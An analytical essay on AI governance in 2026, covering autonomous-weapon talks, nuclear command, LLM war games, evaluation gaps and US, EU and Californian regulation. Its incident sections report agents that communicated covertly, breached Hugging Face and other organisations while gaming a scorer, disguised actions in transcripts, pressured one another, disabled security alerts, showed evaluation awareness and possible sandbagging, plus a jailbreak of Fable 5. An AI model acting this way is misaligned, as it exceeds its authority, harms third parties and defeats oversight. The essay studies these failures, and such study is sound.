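Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans. The UN human rights office says that without a prohibition, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people.

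These proposals would allow a well-controlled system that shoots down drones, the use with the strongest case for benefit. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction by exempting supervised weapons that defend against objects from senior review. The serious disagreement is about weapons that choose people to kill. Those who want a ban think officials should never approve such a weapon, while the directive allows them to approve one that passes review.

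Governments discussed the question in November 2026 at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them.

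Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and said that "the imperative to act remains". Stop Killer Robots' director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Human Rights Watch described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

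The compromise is better than a collapse of the talks, but it doesn't yet commit anyone to anything. If the next two years also fail, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either of those treaties, but both treaties have made the weapons less acceptable. Even a treaty without the main military powers would give its members' Article 36 reviewers a clear rule to apply instead of the general principles they now use.

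### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was important because the two countries agree on little else about military AI, but it isn't a treaty, and neither side can check the other's command systems. It also covers only the decision, so it would allow an AI system to detect the attack, identify the attacker and draft the options for the human who decides.

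A person in that position may have little real control, and their approval may become a formality when nobody can check the machine's reasoning in time. A president who believes that missiles are on their way might have ten minutes or less to respond, too little time to examine the data. If the same system supplies the warning and the evidence for it, the president has no independent evidence to check it against. An officer also has a reason to follow the system, because overruling a correct warning could lose the country's forces, and an officer who follows a false one can at least say that the system recommended it.

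A more accurate warning system can make officers more likely to believe a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, and that a system detects every attack but also gives one false alarm every ten years. Only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, and officers who have seen a few false ones will be sceptical. If AI reduces false alarms to one every thousand years, about 1 alarm in 11 is real. The other 10 are still false, but officers may serve their whole careers without seeing the system make a mistake.

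In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. Petrov could reject the warning because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like and knew that the system was new.

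AI might still help by sorting sensor data faster and giving leaders several more minutes to think. The extra time is valuable if they use it to look for independent confirmation of an attack warning. A government could find out whether its officers would do this by running exercises with false warnings and counting how many they reject. This would test the people and the machine together, which a capability evaluation of the model doesn't do.

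### What war games show

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, with options ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They found a tendency to escalate in the five models they tested, all long since replaced. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes another 2024 study, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

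Payne tested newer models in longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

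| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear threats or displays | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

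These results would be alarming in a real adviser, but they don't predict what a government would do. The models played leaders, so they had no human to persuade. Every game had a winner and losing had no real consequences, so a model may have treated the crisis as a contest to win. Three models and 21 games are also a small sample, and the models on sale in late 2026 may behave differently. Payne himself considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

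To learn how AI advice affects real commanders, researchers would have to put officers with and without an AI adviser through the same simulated crisis and compare their decisions. Some of the advice should be deliberately bad to show how often the officers reject it. Officers in an exercise know that nobody will die, so the results would be better evidence about whether people check advice than about whether they would launch.

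The simulations are more useful for showing how a test can mislead. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Without a deadline, it lost to opponents who exploited its restraint. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that the time limit alone caused the change. But nuclear crises almost always have deadlines, and an evaluator who had seen only the games without them would probably have rated GPT-5.2 the most cautious of the three models.

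## What a judgement before release can miss

An evaluator with a sound procedure can still leave out the condition that matters. GPT-5.2, for example, seemed cautious until Payne gave it a deadline. Sometimes the tests are too easy or too few, or the model may detect that it is being tested. Harm can also occur before anyone has to decide about release, and the system may change after it has been judged.

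### Harm before release

Manufacturers test cars and medical devices before sale because the main danger is to the customer. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI is different because it can endanger the public before its developer releases it. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or an agent could pursue aims that nobody gave it, perhaps during training. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of this.

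METR also considers training harder to reverse than release. A company can stop offering a model, but thieves can take the weights for as long as the company keeps them. Society already expects laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to have strong security long before they have a product, and METR wants the same for AI developers. It thinks developers should forecast what a planned model will be able to do, avoid training one they can't handle safely, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. METR still thinks tests before release are probably necessary, but not sufficient.

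### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It wanted to measure their full hacking ability, so it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review before release would never have examined it.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

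| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
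| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The leaders who handled the July response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI had much of the evidence it needed, but the evidence didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

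METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack couldn't have improved their scores, because they were trying to get around a check that the scorer didn't make.

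An agent had successfully disguised some of its actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The disguises were all small, but they matter because testers rely on transcripts to judge a model. METR's findings are also limited, because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable.

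### Three breaches that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the breaches in six of them. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest breach happened in April and that nobody detected it for about three months.

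The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment had given them access to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes what happened partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but it says its auditing before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

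### Checks before training and internal use

Both companies have since adopted some of what METR proposed in 2025. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done. In August, OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved. This is close to the check before training that METR wanted.

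Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and introduced new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", so outsiders may now see problems long before a release.

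The companies adopted most of these measures only after the breaches, and it's too early to tell how well they work. Forecasting is the least developed part of METR's proposal. AISI has repeatedly underestimated how quickly models' cyber abilities would improve, so a developer can't rely on a forecast to show that a planned model will be manageable. METR also wants independent investigators to find the root causes of incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, the company has to decide whether to keep using the model.

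### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The model may mention this in its written reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model could also stay below a capability threshold by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous capabilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says Anthropic's August risk report treats sandbagging as a possibility.

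Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness affects what its models do. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores how clearly the activity connects awareness of a test to a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached the threshold:

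| Model | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema's main complaint, which seems fair, is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of this effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the other results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the older Claude Opus 4.6 and also warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the results. It pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

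An invented example shows why it is not enough to know how often a model recognises tests on average. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the real situations that tempt it to, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 40% of tests, evaluators will see it break the rule in 1.2% of them. This understates the true rate but is still a useful warning. But suppose it recognises 95% of the tests with the most serious temptations, because those are the hardest to stage convincingly. Evaluators will see it break the rule in only 0.1% of those tests, a twentieth of the true rate, and may conclude that the problem hardly exists.

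Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being trained or graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. If a model thinks a hacking exercise is a test of skill, for example, it might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

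A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. Training models on thousands of artificial situations may give them a reason to doubt that any situation is real.

The usual remedy is to make tests so realistic that nothing in them reveals that they are tests. Anthropic has built scenarios from transcripts of real work inside the company. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them while another model simulates any tool responses. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* simulates a model working inside an AI company. But OpenAI says that an inconsistent tool response can still reveal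 a simulation, and that a newer model may easily spot a setting that seemed realistic to the previous one.

Developers could also give a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, and publish the difference. Models that behaved the same way would deserve more trust, even if they recognised every test. OpenAI has made a start by comparing test results with real use. Encouragingly, models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use.

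### When the system changes after the test

An evaluator tests a model with particular instructions, tools and a harness (the software that connects the model to those tools). After release, a customer may connect the model to company email, the developer may train it further, or someone may have it work with fifty other agents. The earlier test then no longer describes the system people are using, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

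After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. The instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A customer who builds a different harness may lose some of that protection without knowing it.

Suppose a developer tests an agent in its own harness and estimates that it does something seriously unauthorised in one task in a million. A customer then puts the agent into its own software, without the developer's instructions, and the rate rises a hundredfold. Later the customer lets its agents share notes. Each unauthorised action now appears in notes that 20 other agents read, and a quarter of those agents copy it. The customer runs 5,000 tasks a day.

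| System | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|
| As the developer tested it | 1 every 200 days |
| In the customer's own software | 1 every 2 days |
| In the customer's own software, with shared notes | 3 a day |

The developer's test was accurate, and nobody has altered the model. The numbers are invented except for the factor of a hundred, which comes from a hacking test of very difficult tasks, so the difference would probably be smaller for ordinary office work.

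The effect of shared notes resembles what happened in July. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. One agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then messaged it "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, but testing one agent at a time would not have revealed that agents could pressure each other in this way.

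Further training can also make a test out of date. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research prototype. An evaluator who tested an early version would have seen less of it. Similarly, the later of the two versions of Mythos Preview was better at completing cyber ranges than the earlier one.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

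A developer can catch some of these changes by monitoring models in use, and can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI already monitors much of its internal work. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. An evaluator would be very unlikely to think of testing for that before release.

Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures can take a long time to appear, and that its researchers use models differently from how other people do. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents the developer from learning what the model would have done next.

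Withdrawal has been tested less. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a model can be withdrawn after release. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research prototype after the July attack, but no outside customers relied on that model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use every day would be much harder, and a developer might hesitate for weeks while it argued about the evidence. Developers could make this easier by stating before release what finding would trigger a withdrawal, and by keeping the previous version ready for customers to go back to. Neither monitoring nor withdrawal works for models with open weights.

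### Tests that are too easy or too few

When a model passes nearly every task in a test, the result no longer shows how much more it could do. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already reached that level. A model that could do two weeks of work might therefore be hard to distinguish from one that could do two days.

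Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The paper deals with safety evaluations, which measure whether a model's response to a request makes harm more or less likely. Many count refusals, so a model that refused every question about suicide would score very well, even though people who need help would not get it. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that scores can also change with small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged.

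Tests that use single questions miss harm that develops gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A 2% chance of a harmful answer to each message can add up to about 10% over five messages, so testing whole conversations this way can change a score a great deal.

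AI models also mark some of the tests, and they may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if it gives the harmful information. Anthropic recommends checking their marks against those of human experts.

Even well-designed tests can be too few to reveal rare failures. Claude models breached real systems in six of the runs Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. A developer running 1,000 similar tests would have only a 4% chance of seeing a breach. To be 95% confident that a failure was rarer than 1 in 23,500, the developer would need to run about 70,000 tests without seeing one. The true rate was presumably higher among runs in which the model could reach the internet, which is a good reason to concentrate tests on the most dangerous conditions instead of only running more of them.

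A small set of tests can distinguish very different models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models cheat to get a better score. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a rate of 62.8%. But 25 scenarios are too few to establish that Astra would rarely cheat in other situations.

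Developers have begun to use harder tests. Anthropic has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model gives up or breaks the rules. OpenAI has AI auditors that keep altering a situation until a model misbehaves. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This method finds rare failures better than repeating a fixed set of questions, although the auditors may not try every situation either.

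Harder tests can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI says that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the July attack had never been solved by any of its models. Realistic tests carry a similar risk, because real internet access makes a test more convincing but also gives the model a way to do real damage. Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its evaluations with internet access for this reason. That was sensible, but models may find it easier to recognise that the remaining evaluations are tests.

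### What a passed test justifies believing

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 varied tasks without exceeding its instructions. If those tasks are a fair sample of its future work and the agent doesn't behave differently in tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it will exceed its instructions in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tasks. That may be good enough for an agent that drafts letters, but a service that handles a million tasks a day could still exceed its instructions in nearly 1,000 of them.

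The result also applies only to the version, tools and instructions that the developer tested. It would not justify letting the agent work with other agents, or giving it the password to a hospital's network. Nor does it show that earlier versions did no harm during training.

A failed test is often stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model breaks into a network once, evaluators know it can do so under those conditions, whereas a model that doesn't may be unable to, or may only have lacked the right tools or enough attempts. Passing is most informative when skilled testers have had enough time and have tried hard to make the model fail, with the safeguards it will have once deployed. A pass is more useful for comparing models than for proving that any of them is safe.

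A developer that announces that a model passed its tests should say which version it tested, with what tools, how many times, and how hard the testers tried to make it fail. Without those details, a hospital considering the model can't tell whether the result applies to the system it would install.

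## Who should make the judgement

However good the tests are, someone has to read the results and decide whether to release the model. That could be the developer, a government agency, an independent auditor, or the public through its legislature.

| | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and its safeguards best, but less about attackers | Gains from release | Answers to its owners, and to courts after harm | Can change a safeguard within a day |
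| Government agency | Knows more about attackers and weak infrastructure | Has no sales to protect, but faces political pressure | Answers to courts and elected officials, if it gives reasons | Days in an emergency, months for a full review |
| Independent auditor | Can learn a lot if the developer gives it access | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Answers mostly to its client | Weeks |
| Legislature | Knows least about any particular model | Faces lobbying, but gains little from any one release | Answers directly to voters | Years |

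A legislature has the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, because its members are the only decision-makers here whom the public can vote out. But it is too slow to judge individual models, since developers would have replaced most of them before it voted. An agency could apply the legislature's limit to each model, using evidence that the developer supplies and an auditor has checked. In 2026 the US government began making decisions about individual models before Congress had set a limit.

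### A voluntary review with a classified standard

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Before Trump signed the order, the administration cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

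The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might also decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

Under section 3(c), officials can't use the order's review provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. But section 5 expressly preserves the powers officials have under other laws, and the administration used one of them ten days later.

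### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
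| 26 June | The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter covered every foreign national, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

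According to Freifeld's Reuters report on the letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was.

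Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the flaws Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can yet prevent every jailbreak.

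A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration says that Amazon and five other companies used Fable 5 to reach the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and that Anthropic didn't take the government's concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had first asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that it had never refused to fix anything.

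The public evidence favours Anthropic on the main question, whether the jailbreak unlocked anything that older models couldn't do. Anthropic named the models it had tested, while the official gave no test results. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from this conclusion, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't publish. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

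Anthropic and the officials may also have meant different things by "acceptable". Anthropic applied the test of marginal risk, arguing that Fable 5 added little to what attackers could already do. Officials may have wanted safeguards that were harder to get around, or a company that responded faster when someone got around them. Without a published standard, Anthropic couldn't know which test it had to pass.

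Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

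### Whether this amounted to licensing

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the current arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". It complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private because it had no way to appeal. Cato also opposes drug-style approval for AI, but considers the current arrangement worse in some ways because a formal regulator would have to give reasons that companies could contest. It wants Congress to write clear rules that also limit the regulator.

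Kessler's testimony supports the charge. S&P Global reports that a congressman questioned whether the government could make the next company come forward, and Kessler answered that the industry had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers bypass the review. A review isn't very voluntary if companies that decline it can expect restrictions. Cooperating didn't protect Anthropic either, though it had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic couldn't have gone through the order's new review process, because agencies had until August to design it.

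The government's case is mostly about speed and national security. The government acted three days after the release, and an is-informed letter doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation would mean more national security. If officials had good reason to believe that Fable 5 gave the public Mythos 5's abilities, waiting months for a formal rule would have been irresponsible.

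The government also has a sound reason to classify the hacking test. If the test were public, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and adversaries could learn which attacks worry the government most. But neither risk justifies secrecy about how long a review takes, what happens to a model that does badly or how its developer can appeal.

The administration has kept its AI framework secret. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was finished but wouldn't reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it told a handful of companies that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies the administration hadn't briefed would stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Secrecy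 is likely to hurt small developers most, because large ones can ask officials what they want.

The legal basis for the Fable 5 controls is also uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad. If a court decided it doesn't, the government could lose its main way of stopping a release. Duncan (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick in June whether other companies should expect the same treatment.

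Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Congress could write one that still lets officials act almost as quickly. For example, officials could suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would lapse after two weeks unless they gave the company their reasons and persuaded a judge to extend it. The judge could see classified evidence in private. Lutnick's letter had no time limit and applied "until further notice".

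In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that under the voluntary review, the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors and leaving the final decision to federal agencies. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so that a rural hospital or a small security firm could see whether it qualifies.

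The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which is still fighting Anthropic in court, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The proposal also wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because Lutnick acted under export law, not the executive order.

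### British access to American models

An evaluator in another country has no stake in American politics or in the developer's sales. Britain's AISI is the best-known example. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and later found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out attacks that nobody had requested. But its early access depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and therefore on whether the US government tolerates those agreements.

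In September 2026, news outlets claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

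The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed this request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since confirmed that AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that the testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

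The reversal is good for Americans as well as the British. If the White House can decide which outsiders see a model first, it can also delay findings that embarrass an American company or its own reviewers. A written agreement between the two governments would give AISI more security than a request that officials can make and withdraw in private.

### What developers must do now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but those that sign the EU's Code of Practice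 must first judge the risks acceptable by their own criteria.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million, whereas a company with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of €1.5 billion in Europe.

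SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, as in the FRONTIER Act;
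- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude large losses that build up over many smaller incidents. If a model helped 1,000 criminals steal $2 million each in separate attacks, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the limit. The definition suits a pathogen or an attack on a power grid much better than a steady rise in ordinary crime, which accounts for most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate.

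*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own precautions while government checks their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen outside assessment, since companies' disclosures are useful only if somebody can check them. Illinois has adopted a similar framework that also requires audits. New York's version takes effect in January 2027. None of the federal bills described earlier has become law.

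The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised internal risk reviews, outside audits and independent reviews of the auditors' reports by their boards. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies will try to keep their systems from hacking others unintentionally. Such an audit might catch agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but it could easily miss a model that works as intended for a user who wants to build a weapon.

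On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force has 120 days to examine the risks and existing laws. Clayton has already said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. Those laws mostly apply after the harm has occurred, so they do little about a pandemic whose damage no company could pay for.

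The Force met the accord's signatories on 3 December. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

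### Who pays and chooses the auditors

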